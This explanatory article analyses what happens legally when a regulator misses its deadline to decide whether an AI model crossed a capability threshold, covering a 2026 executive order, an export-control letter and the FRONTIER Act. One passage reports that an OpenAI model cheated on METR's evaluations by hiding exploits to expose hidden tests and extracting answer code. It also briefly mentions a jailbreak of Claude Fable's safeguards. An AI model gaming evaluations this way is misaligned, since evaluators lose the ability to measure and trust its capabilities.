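# What Happens When a Regulator Misses Its Deadline to Decide Whether an AI System Crossed a Capability Threshold

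## What is a default outcome, and why would an AI threshold need one?

A default outcome is the legal result that follows when an authority misses a deadline for making a decision. Planning, chemical and environmental law all contain examples. The idea matters for artificial intelligence because a law may restrict an AI system once it can do a specified dangerous thing, and somebody then has to decide by a set date whether a particular system can do it.

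In such a law, the capability line describes what a system must be able to do before the restriction applies. The threshold determination is the official finding that a system has or has not crossed that line, and the designated body is the agency, official or panel that the law charges with making the finding. An event such as a developer's notice or the end of a training run starts the clock on the body's deadline. The default outcome is what the law says will happen if the body has not decided by then. An AI bill that doesn't specify one leaves that case unaddressed.

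In a hypothetical case, a statute restricts any model that can automate AI research beyond a stated line, out of concern that such a model would speed up the development of its successors. A developer notifies a five-member board that its newest model may be close to the line. The board has 60 days to decide whether the model is over it. Day 60 passes without a finding or a request for more time. On day 61, the developer needs to know whether it may keep using the model.

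### Restriction, clearance, or no consequence

Under automatic restriction, the developer may not develop, use or release the model until the board decides. Similarly, a child whose parents have not returned the permission slip for a school trip stays behind, although nobody has judged the trip unsafe. The legal device is usually a hammer clause, which puts a rule or restriction into force automatically if an agency misses its deadline. The US hazardous-waste amendments of 1984 did this for certain disposal methods.

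Under automatic clearance, by contrast, the developer may proceed if the board does not object in time. A lease might work the same way, allowing a tenant to paint the kitchen if the landlord does not object within two weeks. Deemed approval is a stronger version, in which the law treats the application as if the agency had granted it. This puts the developer in the position of a permit holder, whereas plain clearance only removes an obstacle.

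Many deadlines have no default outcome, so nothing changes automatically when they pass. If a phone company promises to answer complaints within ten working days and misses that deadline, the complaint simply remains unanswered. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay*, a guide for US lawmakers last updated in 2018, cites a statute expressing the "sense of Congress" that the immigration agency should process benefit applications within 180 days. Nothing happens automatically if the agency takes longer. Binding deadlines can also lack an automatic consequence, though someone may be able to ask a court to order a decision.

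When a statute sets a deadline but no consequence for missing it, the rule that applied during the board's review stays in force and acts as the default outcome. Such a deadline is therefore less neutral than it looks. If the developer was free to use the model during the review, the board's silence has the same effect as clearance for as long as it lasts. If the statute barred use until the board ruled, the model remains restricted.

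### What is the board being silent about?

The starting position depends in turn on which decision is late, and it is easy to run several together.

Whether a system crossed a capability threshold is a question of fact. If the regulator misses its deadline, the question has no official answer, but the system's capabilities are unchanged. A law could treat the system as having crossed the threshold, but the public record would then contain a finding that nobody made, and people might rely on it in later disputes about similar models. It seems cleaner for the law to attach a consequence to the absence of a finding and leave the factual question open.

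When a regulator is deciding whether to permit the release of a new system, the public does not yet have the model. Automatic restriction keeps the model unreleased, which delays access to it. Automatic clearance allows the developer to release it, and that release may be permanent if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that anyone needs to run a copy.

For a threshold on automating AI research, though, release may be the wrong thing to control. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks of 2026 examining how far Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses AI to speed up its own research. According to The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the systems behind the speed-up were unreleased internal models. A default that only blocked release would not have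 affected them. Blocking internal use would have, but it would also have halted work already under way, which is much more serious than keeping a product off the market for another month.

A default outcome also determines whether a restriction already in force continues. Suppose the board found that an earlier model crossed the threshold and issued a six-month order restricting it, but the six months end before the board votes on renewal. If the order is subject to lapse, meaning that it expires on a fixed date unless the board renews it, the restriction ends even though no one has judged the model safe. If the order instead runs until the board withdraws it, the model stays restricted, although no one has decided that it is still dangerous.

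So a clause that preserved the existing position whenever the board failed to act would have different effects in different situations. An unreleased model would stay off the market, but its developer could keep using it internally. A model under an open-ended order would stay under that order. A drafter who had only one of these situations in mind might not foresee the effects in the others.

### Why a body might not decide

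US federal agencies have missed more than 1,400 statutory deadlines, according to Mastrodimos (2023) in the *Stanford Law Review*. *Setting the Regulatory Agenda* (Bertelli and Doherty, 2019) also describes agencies as regularly missing deadlines, even though control over timing is one way legislators steer agencies, as *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) argues. Much of this evidence concerns general regulations, which take one to two years on average. A finding about one model is a smaller task, so the same failure rate should not be assumed to apply, but the causes of delay are probably similar.

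The Congressional Research Service lists staff shortages and other urgent work among the reasons for agency delay. AI could add to the backlog. The three internal models in METR's Anthropic study finished training in July, August–September and September–October. If each had triggered a 60-day review, a board could easily have had overlapping cases from a single company.

The board may also lack information that only the developer holds. Boston 25 News reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR described its access to Anthropic's data as unprecedented, but the company still denied a small number of its requests. A board also cannot safely substitute the developer's own conclusion for the data. When METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in an Anthropic risk report in May, it judged that the report did not adequately support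 its conclusion, partly because the staff survey behind it was small and coarsely worded. The law can address missing information through tolling, which stops the clock for a stated reason, for example until the developer hands over the test logs. Without tolling, a board that lacks the logs on day 60 has to guess or issue no decision.

A five-member board can still deadlock, because one vacancy or one member with a conflict of interest leaves four, who can split two against two. Deadlock differs from lateness because the board has voted on time but still has not determined whether the system crossed the threshold. A statute that refers only to a board that "fails to act" leaves unclear whether a tie counts.

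Political pressure is harder to see from outside. The Congressional Research Service includes capture by special interests, misplaced priorities and mismanagement among the causes of delay. A board member who does not want to rule against a powerful company, or against a president who favours it, may find it easier to keep the item off the agenda than to sign a weak decision. A government shutdown can delay a decision even when nobody wants a delay. An agency without appropriated money sends most of its staff home, but the deadline keeps running unless the statute pauses it. A shutdown of a few weeks would use up a good part of the board's 60 days.

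### When an honest board cannot tell

Even with enough staff, full access and no one pressuring it, the board may be unable to decide whether a system crossed the threshold, because recent models have become hard to measure.

The clearest case is GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR evaluated in June 2026. METR usually measures models by their 50% time horizon, which is how long a human would need for tasks that the AI completes half the time, not how long the AI itself runs (eWEEK, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks, some of which take people a few minutes and some a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

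The model cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden test suite. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. The result depended on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

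| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

If the statute had set its threshold at 100 hours, counting the attempts as failures would put the model's estimate and its whole interval below the threshold. Counting them as successes would put the model far above it. Leaving them out would give an estimate below the threshold, but with an interval running from well under it to more than a hundred times the threshold. Three board members could each choose a defensible scoring rule and reach three different answers. Another month of testing would not necessarily settle the disagreement, because part of it is about what should count as a capability.

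METR regarded none of the three figures as a robust measurement, but it still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's own safety framework. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-run trend, which suggested that the model was not much more capable than its rivals. So a board can still reach a conclusion when a measurement fails. But this reasoning works only while the leading models are well below the threshold, because as they approach it, being about as capable as the others is no longer reassuring.

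Cheating is not the only thing that makes capability hard to measure. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, says the interval is so wide because the model succeeded on some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little evidence of its upper limit. The scale itself is also open to dispute, and so would be any statutory threshold set in hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

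Harder tests help, but they don't make measurement easy. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and still described measurement as becoming more difficult. Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that in one new task, models designed evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. Performance on real research work also varies by task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October its agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring a training run and 25% for writing the code that serves a model to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI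 are Wrong*, cites company data of this kind as evidence that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do in practice. A board deciding whether a model "can automate AI research" would have to specify which research the model must be able to do, and how reliably.

The nearest real counterpart to the 60-day review is METR's Anthropic study. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the threshold Anthropic has set itself as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August the company said it did not believe its models had reached that point. METR worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), so a 60-day limit would have expired on 11 October with the work unfinished. METR published on 5 November. Its benchmark-based estimate was 1.9 times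 the earlier rate of progress, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and its wider judgement allowed anything from 1.3 to 3, so both ranges include Anthropic's threshold of 2.

People who knew the material gave different answers. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a comment by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, that the threshold looked already crossed. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it "hard to say exactly how much". He promised the company's own account of where it stood. Members of METR's team also disagreed with one another, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

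METR had no statutory deadline and did not have to give a yes or no, so the study does not prove that 60 days is too short. With a deadline, it might have reported sooner and with wider error bars. A law could have a similar effect on a board by telling it to decide on the balance of probabilities rather than wait for a robust measurement. That would prevent some of the missed deadlines caused by genuine doubt, but it would not help a board that is split two to two or whose staff are furloughed in a government shutdown.

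## What do AI laws and bills now say happens if the regulator stays silent?

US officials and lawmakers wrote several rules for dangerous AI models in 2026, but few of them specify what happens if nobody decides. President Trump signed an order in June that lets the government examine new models before release, but it sets no date for a finding. Ten days later, the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models by letter. In July, six members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act, under which some missed deadlines would end a restriction, some would prolong one, and one delay would keep a safety duty from ever starting.

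### The order of 2 June

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, concerns cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. It gave a group of agencies 60 days to build a classified testing process and set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) gives the deadline as 1 August. Under the order, the threshold determination "shall be made by the Director of NSA", the National Security Agency, in consultation with other officials.

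No consequence follows if the agencies miss the 60 days. Without a threshold there are no covered models, and developers carry on as before.

The 60 days apply only to building the system. For a particular model, the order calls for a voluntary framework in which a developer can ask the government whether its model is covered. The developer can then give the government access to a covered model for "up to 30 days" before releasing it to other trusted partners. This period caps the government's access, counting back from a release date the developer chooses, and the government doesn't have to make a finding by the end of it. If the government has raised no objection, or hasn't answered at all, the developer may release the model.

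If the government stays silent, the developer is therefore free to release its model. The silence is not deemed approval, so the developer could not later cite it as a finding that the model was below the threshold.

It is also hard to tell which official would have missed the deadline. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses that the head of an intelligence agency makes the final determination, rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. That makes clear who decides the threshold, but for an individual model, the order refers only to developers engaging "the Federal Government" to find out whether it is covered, and names no official who must reply. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) adds that the designation process may let the government widen or narrow its review without telling the public. An outsider might therefore be unable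 to tell whether officials failed to decide or decided in secret.

The length of the access period was negotiated. According to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. METR's study of Anthropic, which addressed a different question, took 11 weeks, so 30 days may often be too short for a hard case. A longer period would have given the agencies more time to look, but the developer would still have been free to proceed when it ended.

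Under the order's general provisions, the agencies must carry it out only "subject to the availability of appropriations", so a shutdown could stop the work. The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer facing a delay cannot use it to demand an answer in court.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, a version of its most capable model, Mythos 5, with extra safeguards for public use. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is informed" letter, a notice that a particular company needs a licence for a particular item. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence to export or transfer the Mythos and Fable models, or to give any foreign person access to them anywhere, even if that person worked for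 Anthropic.

Anthropic responded by disabling both models for its customers. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, traces the letter to a report from a trusted partner, which CNN learned was Amazon. The partner had found what the government called a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards that gave it Mythos-level capabilities. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses.

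The letter relied on existing law. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* identifies the main authority as a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on "emerging and foundational technologies". That power was broad enough for officials to act on a report about one weakness. Congress had not written an AI capability threshold into the provision, and the episode did not begin with a finding under the June order.

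A licence requirement reverses the default in the June order. Until the department grants a licence or withdraws the requirement, the company may not provide the access, however long officials take. Officials lifted the restriction on Anthropic in stages. On 26 June they eased some limits on Mythos, allowing its release to selected entities that the government had approved. On 30 June Lutnick ended the remaining limits in a second letter, which said a licence was "no longer required", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

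The restriction ended after eighteen days, which suggests that restriction by default need not last long. But both sides had strong reasons to settle. Anthropic had taken its best models off the market weeks after filing for a stock-market listing, and its executives were talking directly to Lutnick. A smaller company, or one dealing with a department less interested in the case, might have waited much longer under the same letter.

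OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a less formal process that same month. The White House asked OpenAI to limit the release to a small number of government-approved partners. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that chief executive Sam Altman agreed to start with a preview for such partners before making the model more widely available. Such a request has no legal force, so it has no legal default. In practice, official silence kept a prospective partner out, because only approved partners got the preview. OpenAI complied but objected to the arrangement as a "long-term default".

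### Is this licensing in practice?

The June order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Critics can point out that, within a month, one leading developer had needed government permission to restore its models to foreign users, and another had released a model only to partners that officials had cleared. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Ropes & Gray had already described the order as a voluntary framework with mandatory implications.

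The administration has answered partly through the order's disclaimer and partly through Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls. He told a House committee that the Anthropic letter had not gone through a review by several agencies and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). His statement addresses a complaint about procedure, but not whether companies now need the government's approval in practice.

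The administration can defend both documents on their wording. The disclaimer covers only the order's own section on frontier models, and a later clause preserves the authority that other laws give departments. The licence that applied for 18 days came from export law, not the order. Whether export law extends that far is a separate dispute, and Ghaffary and Eastland report that the letter raised that question.

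The licensing argument seems right about June 2026 but weaker as a description of a permanent system, because two companies in one month do not show that every developer of a strong model must get approval. The Anthropic case is some evidence for a permanent system, since Lutnick wrote in his letter of 30 June that the company had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models.

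The effect of silence therefore depended on which instrument officials had chosen. A developer who heard nothing could release under the order but could not restore access under the letter. Developers had no reliable way to know beforehand which they would face, and the public had little information either. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government had not published the directive, which became known through Anthropic's announcement.

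### The FRONTIER Act and who would decide

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a 2026 U.S. House bill, would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heavier duties would fall on companies above certain revenue and spending levels, the highest being $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI development costs over three years. Developers can calculate these figures themselves, so the duties would apply without an official finding.

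A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the computing and money thresholds but not lower them, and would have to review them at least every two years. If the Under Secretary skipped a review, the thresholds would stay the same, and the law would gradually cover more models because training runs tend to get bigger.

Each large developer would set its own capability thresholds, publish them in a safety framework, and assess its models against them. Before or at release, the developer would publish a report that includes its risk assessments. It would not have to wait for an official to reply before releasing the model.

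Section 8 of the bill comes closest to a threshold determination. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding that the model "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons, certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

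This differs from the hypothetical board's question of whether a model can automate AI research. Section 8 covers internal use, but its list of dangers does not include speeding up research. The Secretary would have to connect the speed-up to one of the listed kinds of incident and show that the risk was present or impending. A model could be well past a research threshold without meeting that test.

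The Secretary would also have no duty to act. An independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by the Under Secretary, would have to refer a model to the Secretary within 72 hours of concluding that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The referral is "for consideration of an emergency order", but the bill sets no deadline for deciding whether to issue one. If the Secretary did nothing, the developer could keep using the model. The Secretary would have to report to Congress twice a year on the orders issued under section 8, but the bill's list of what the report must contain does not include referrals on which the Secretary took no action.

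### If the Secretary misses a date

Once the Secretary does act, strict time limits apply. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order expires after 45 days, and a final order expires after 90 unless the Secretary renews it on a new finding. Both are examples of lapse, whose uses and risks a later section discusses. The bill's text adds conditions that make a missed date more serious than it appears in the summary.

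The Secretary can serve a provisional order on a developer after only a preliminary determination, and can skip the usual notice and chance to fix the problem if the danger is too imminent to wait for them. The developer then has ten days to request an expedited hearing. The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of receiving the request.

If the developer requests a hearing on day 10, the decision is due on day 40. The provisional order lapses on day 45 at the latest, so the Secretary then has at most five days to replace it with a final order. The final order requires a full written finding, and the Secretary can issue it only after deciding the hearing and while the provisional order is still in force.

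If a government shutdown sends the hearing staff home and day 45 arrives without a decision, the provisional order lapses. The Secretary cannot then issue a final order, because the hearing is undecided and there is no longer a provisional order to replace. A second provisional order against the same or substantially similar activity requires facts "materially different from those on which the prior provisional order rested".

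The result is an unusually durable automatic clearance, because the Secretary could not restrict the model again under section 8 on the evidence that justified the first order. A new test result might count as a materially different fact, but the bill doesn't define the phrase, and the developer's lawyers would surely argue that the danger was the same as before.

An early decision starts a seven-day deadline for issuing a final order. If the Secretary upholds the provisional order at a hearing on day 20, that order lapses on day 27 unless a final order replaces it first. If the department then took two weeks to draft the written finding, the restriction would lapse before the draft was finished.

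A final order also lapses if the Secretary doesn't renew it in time. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but must first make a new finding "based on the facts as they exist at the time of renewal". Restarting a lapsed order would require a new provisional order, and the bar on repeating old facts would apply again. If the provisional and final orders both ran for the longest permitted time, the first renewal would be due after about 135 days.

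One deadline in section 8 has the opposite effect. A developer under an order may apply to have it withdrawn, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. If no answer comes, the order "remains effective and enforceable until it lapses". The Secretary must also withdraw an order once the danger is over, but the order does not end automatically when the conditions for withdrawal are met. A developer that fixed the fault in the first week of a final order could wait nearly twelve weeks for the restriction to run out.

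Under the bill, these two failures put the public at greater risk than developers. A developer whose application goes unanswered remains under the order for at most the rest of its 90 days, unless the Secretary renews it. If the hearing or the renewal is late, a model that the Secretary considered an imminent danger can return to use, and the Secretary may be unable to stop it again on the same facts. There is a reasonable case for a time limit on such a large emergency power, because courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order existed. But the sponsors could keep the 45-day limit and still relax the ban on repeat orders, allowing one new order when the only problem was a late hearing.

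Another gap concerns evidence. Before making a full finding, the Secretary must prepare a technical assessment, but only if the department has published methods that bear on the question. A department that has published none would therefore have one fewer step to complete before restricting a model. Published methods would be most useful when measurements are disputed, as with METR's of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the department might find it easier to act without them in those cases.

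The public might not learn that a provisional order had lapsed. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, renewals and withdrawals, but not provisional orders. If a provisional order lapsed because a hearing ran late, the Secretary would have seven days to tell four congressional committees that it had ended and why, though some of the explanation could be classified.

### Duties that wait for the regulator

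Some of the bill's most important deadlines come long before any emergency. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to issue rules on safety frameworks, on licensing verification organisations, and on what counts as a major change to a model or framework. The bill sets no consequence for missing any of these deadlines. The effect of a delay depends on how each rule connects to developers' duties.

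A late rule would have a limited effect on safety frameworks. Large developers would still have to write, follow and publish a framework within a year of enactment or 90 days of first qualifying, whichever is later. The bill itself lists what the framework must contain. Without the rule, developers would have more freedom over how demanding to make it, but the Under Secretary's silence would not excuse them from publishing one.

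The verification requirement is more vulnerable to inaction by the regulator. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed organisation to judge whether their safeguards are adequate, but only from one year, at the earliest, after the Under Secretary "first licenses an IVO" (independent verification organisation). If the Under Secretary never grants a licence, the duty never begins. A delay in granting the first licence would postpone the duty by the same amount of time for companies that already qualify. It would also weaken the emergency power, because no licensed verifier would exist to send the 72-hour warnings.

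The delay could happen without anyone intending it. A new office might struggle to recruit people who can judge verification methods, or might find no applicant independent enough of the AI industry to license. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on how many organisations had licences and whether they could meet demand, which would make the delay visible but not end it.

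The bill's limits on state law would widen the gap. They would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, independent auditing and incident reporting. The bill sets no later starting date for these limits, so they would apply even before the first licence is issued. There could then be an indefinite period in which federal verification has not begun and states cannot add their own. Large developers would still need a yearly outside audit, but it would check whether a company follows its own framework, while the licensed verifiers would judge whether that framework is good enough.

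The opposite problem could arise with registration. Starting one year after enactment, a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid a fee. The Under Secretary prescribes the statement's form and sets the fee. If the Under Secretary had done neither by the end of that year, a literal reading would leave developers unable to comply and subject to penalties of $10,000 a day. A court would probably try to avoid that result, but the drafters could prevent the dispute by delaying the ban until the form was ready.

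Incident reporting also depends on the Under Secretary acting on time. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours through a mechanism that the Under Secretary is supposed to create within 180 days. The bill names no other place to send reports if the mechanism is late, though it separately requires developers to tell law enforcement when an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury.

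### What the bill would change, and where it stands

Section 8 would also limit the government's ability to repeat the June episode. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through section 8, and any such restriction imposed another way would be unenforceable. Instead of negotiating informally, the government would have to provide a written basis, a hearing and an end date. But if officials based an export restriction on some other national-security ground, they could argue that section 8 did not apply. The bill might therefore have stopped a letter like Lutnick's, or might only have changed its wording.

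Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presented the FRONTIER Act on 23 July as a way to protect the public from catastrophic risk while giving developers clear rules (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill was referred that day to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). It had not become law by the start of December.

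The bill's politics changed after Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan, a Democrat, was reworking the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. The new version would override only less strict state laws, which could let states fill part of the gap left by a late verification licence. It would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. These requirements are closer to the research threshold in the hypothetical case, but they are not restrictions. The reported changes do not include new time limits for emergency orders.

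Any version that did not pass before the old Congress ended in early January would have to start again in the new one. Pressure to let the government stop dangerous models is likely to continue. Lau and colleagues also describe a plan from the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, that would let the government halt deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks.

The table compares the effects of official silence under the order, the letter and the July version of the bill.

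| Decision | Who decides | Time limit | If no decision comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| June order: set the cyber threshold | NSA director | 60 days for the agencies' process | No model is covered; developers may release |
| June order: say whether one model is covered | "The Federal Government" | None; access lasts up to 30 days | Developer may release |
| June letter: allow foreign access to Mythos and Fable | Commerce Department | Restriction ended by a second letter after 18 days | Access stays barred |
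| FRONTIER Act: act on a verifier's warning | Commerce Secretary | None | Developer may keep using the model |
| FRONTIER Act: decide a hearing on a provisional order | Commerce Secretary | 30 days from the request | Order lapses by day 45; no repeat on the same facts |
| FRONTIER Act: renew a final order | Commerce Secretary | Before its 90 days end | Order lapses; a restart needs materially different facts |
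| FRONTIER Act: answer a request to withdraw an order | Commerce Secretary | 14 days | Order continues until it lapses |
| FRONTIER Act: license the first verifier | Under Secretary for AI Security | Rules due in 180 days; no date for the licence | Duty to hire a verifier never begins |

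## What happens when a law sets a deadline but no consequence?

When a US statute sets a deadline but no consequence for missing it, the existing legal position generally continues until the agency acts, and anyone who wants a decision sooner has to ask a federal court to order one. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 law on how federal agencies make decisions, requires them to finish matters "within a reasonable time". Under its section 706(1), courts can "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed".

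Suppose the hypothetical AI board is a federal agency, its statute says it "shall" decide within 60 days, and the board has missed that deadline. A challenger must show that they have a right to sue and that the board was required to make a specific decision. Some courts also require the challenger to show that the delay is unreasonable.

### Who can sue, and over what

To have standing, the right to bring a case, a challenger needs a concrete injury of their own, not just a general wish that the government would obey the law. *Compelling Compliance* (Sylvester, 2024) uses the REAL ID Act of 2005 as an example. The Act set federal standards for driving licences after the September 11 attacks, and its original 2008 deadline had slipped to 2025 when Sylvester wrote. A citizen who had only missed out on better security could not sue over the delay, but a business that lost money because of it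 might be able to.

Deadline suits over an AI threshold would be better at ending restrictions than at starting them. A developer that cannot use its model during the review loses money every day, so it can easily show the injury needed to sue. If the developer may use the model during the review, it has no reason to challenge the delay. The people who want a decision are then members of the public, who would find it harder to show an injury because they share the risk with everyone else.

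Outsiders sometimes succeed. Mastrodimos cites a government count of 141 suits over missed Endangered Species Act deadlines between 2005 and 2015, involving 1,441 species. States have another route, because the Supreme Court let Missouri challenge a student-loan forgiveness plan that would cost the state's loan servicer money. A state that could show similar losses from an AI model might try the same argument.

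In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), challengers wanted the Bureau of Land Management to protect wilderness areas from off-road vehicles. The Supreme Court unanimously held that judges can compel an agency to take only a discrete action that the law requires, which ruled out a general complaint about how the bureau managed its land. Justice Scalia gave an agency's failure to make a decision by a statutory deadline as an example of inaction that judges can remedy, so a court should be able to compel the board to issue its 60-day finding.

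Small differences in a statute's wording can defeat a suit. The Congressional Research Service describes one suit that failed because the statute said the Commerce Secretary "may" prepare a plan to protect fish. Another, over the Interior Department's environmental procedures after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, failed even though the department had left a review unfinished for more than six years, because the court found that the duty to review did not include a duty to finish. On that reasoning, a verifier's referral under the FRONTIER Act would probably not entitle anyone to a decision.

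It also matters who set the deadline. Courts generally do not enforce a president's deadlines, because the president is not an agency under the APA, so a suit to enforce the 60-day deadline in the June order would have had little chance of success. But Mastrodimos found that most courts have enforced deadlines that agencies set for themselves by regulation. If the Commerce Department adopted a rule requiring itself to answer every verifier's warning within ten days, a court might enforce that deadline.

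### How long is too long?

Once a challenger has shown that an agency missed a statutory deadline, the outcome depends partly on which court hears the case. In *Forest Guardians v. Babbitt* (1999), the Interior Secretary had missed a one-year deadline to designate habitat for an endangered minnow. He blamed a backlog that built up after Congress froze spending for 13 months. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that courts had no discretion to accept this excuse, because the Administrative Procedure Act says they "shall" compel action unlawfully withheld, and "'shall' means shall". The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, takes the same view.

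The D.C. Circuit, which hears many of the country's cases against federal agencies, still weighs whether to issue an order. It uses the factors from *Telecommunications Research & Action Center v. FCC* (1984), known as the TRAC factors:

- The time an agency takes must follow a "rule of reason".
- A timetable set by Congress can help define what is reasonable.
- Delay is less tolerable when human health and welfare are at stake than when the matter is economic.
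- The court should consider how an order would affect the agency's other priorities.
- The court should also consider whose interests the delay harms, and how much.
- A delay can be unreasonable even if the agency has done nothing improper.

In the 1984 case, the Federal Communications Commission had gone five years without deciding whether AT&T owed its customers refunds. The court accepted the delay, mainly because the commission said it was now moving quickly.

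When courts decide whether a delay is unreasonable, its length usually matters most, according to the Congressional Research Service. The D.C. Circuit has said that a reasonable time is "counted in weeks or months, not years", but in practice courts often start finding delays unreasonable only after two or three years. The limit can be shorter when health is at stake. One court found that five months was too long to answer a petition on a public-health risk that the agency had already studied.

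The health factor would partly offset the developer's advantage on standing. A developer seeking an overdue decision so it can sell its model has a mostly economic complaint, while a group worried about a catastrophe can argue that lives are at stake. For a threshold on automating AI research, though, the danger is less direct, and the government's lawyers would probably point that out.

If the challenger wins, the court can order the board to decide but cannot tell it what to decide. Judges followed this rule before the APA existed. The new deadline can be soon. One court gave the workplace-safety agency 30 days to propose a rule on a toxic gas, and another gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days to propose one on lead dust. Courts can also tell the two sides to negotiate a timetable, as one did in a suit over late food-safety rules. Open Casebook's *Center for Food Safety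 v. Hamburg* questions whether a second deadline is enough to remedy missing the first, although the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) eventually issued all the rules.

An order like this would work on a board that was avoiding the decision, but it could not produce missing test logs or clarify a disputed measurement. If the board had split two to two, a second vote could also end in a tie.

### A late finding is usually still valid

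If the board finds on day 90 that the model crossed the threshold, the developer might argue that the board's power ended on day 60, but that argument would probably fail. In *Dolan v. United States* (2010), the Supreme Court recognised that some deadlines exist to make officials act faster, and that an official who misses one can still act. *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (Wu, 2025) explains that, in practice, taking away an agency's power would be a strange punishment if the agency never wanted to do the job. Justice Scalia once argued that an agency that misses the deadline for making a rule should lose its authority to make it, but courts have not adopted that view.

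Congress can still write a deadline that ends an agency's power. For example, an agency may lose access to money it hasn't committed by a set date. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would work similarly. In the earlier example of a late hearing, a challenger would have only five days to sue and win before the provisional order lapsed. The developer would be the obvious challenger, but it would benefit from the delay.

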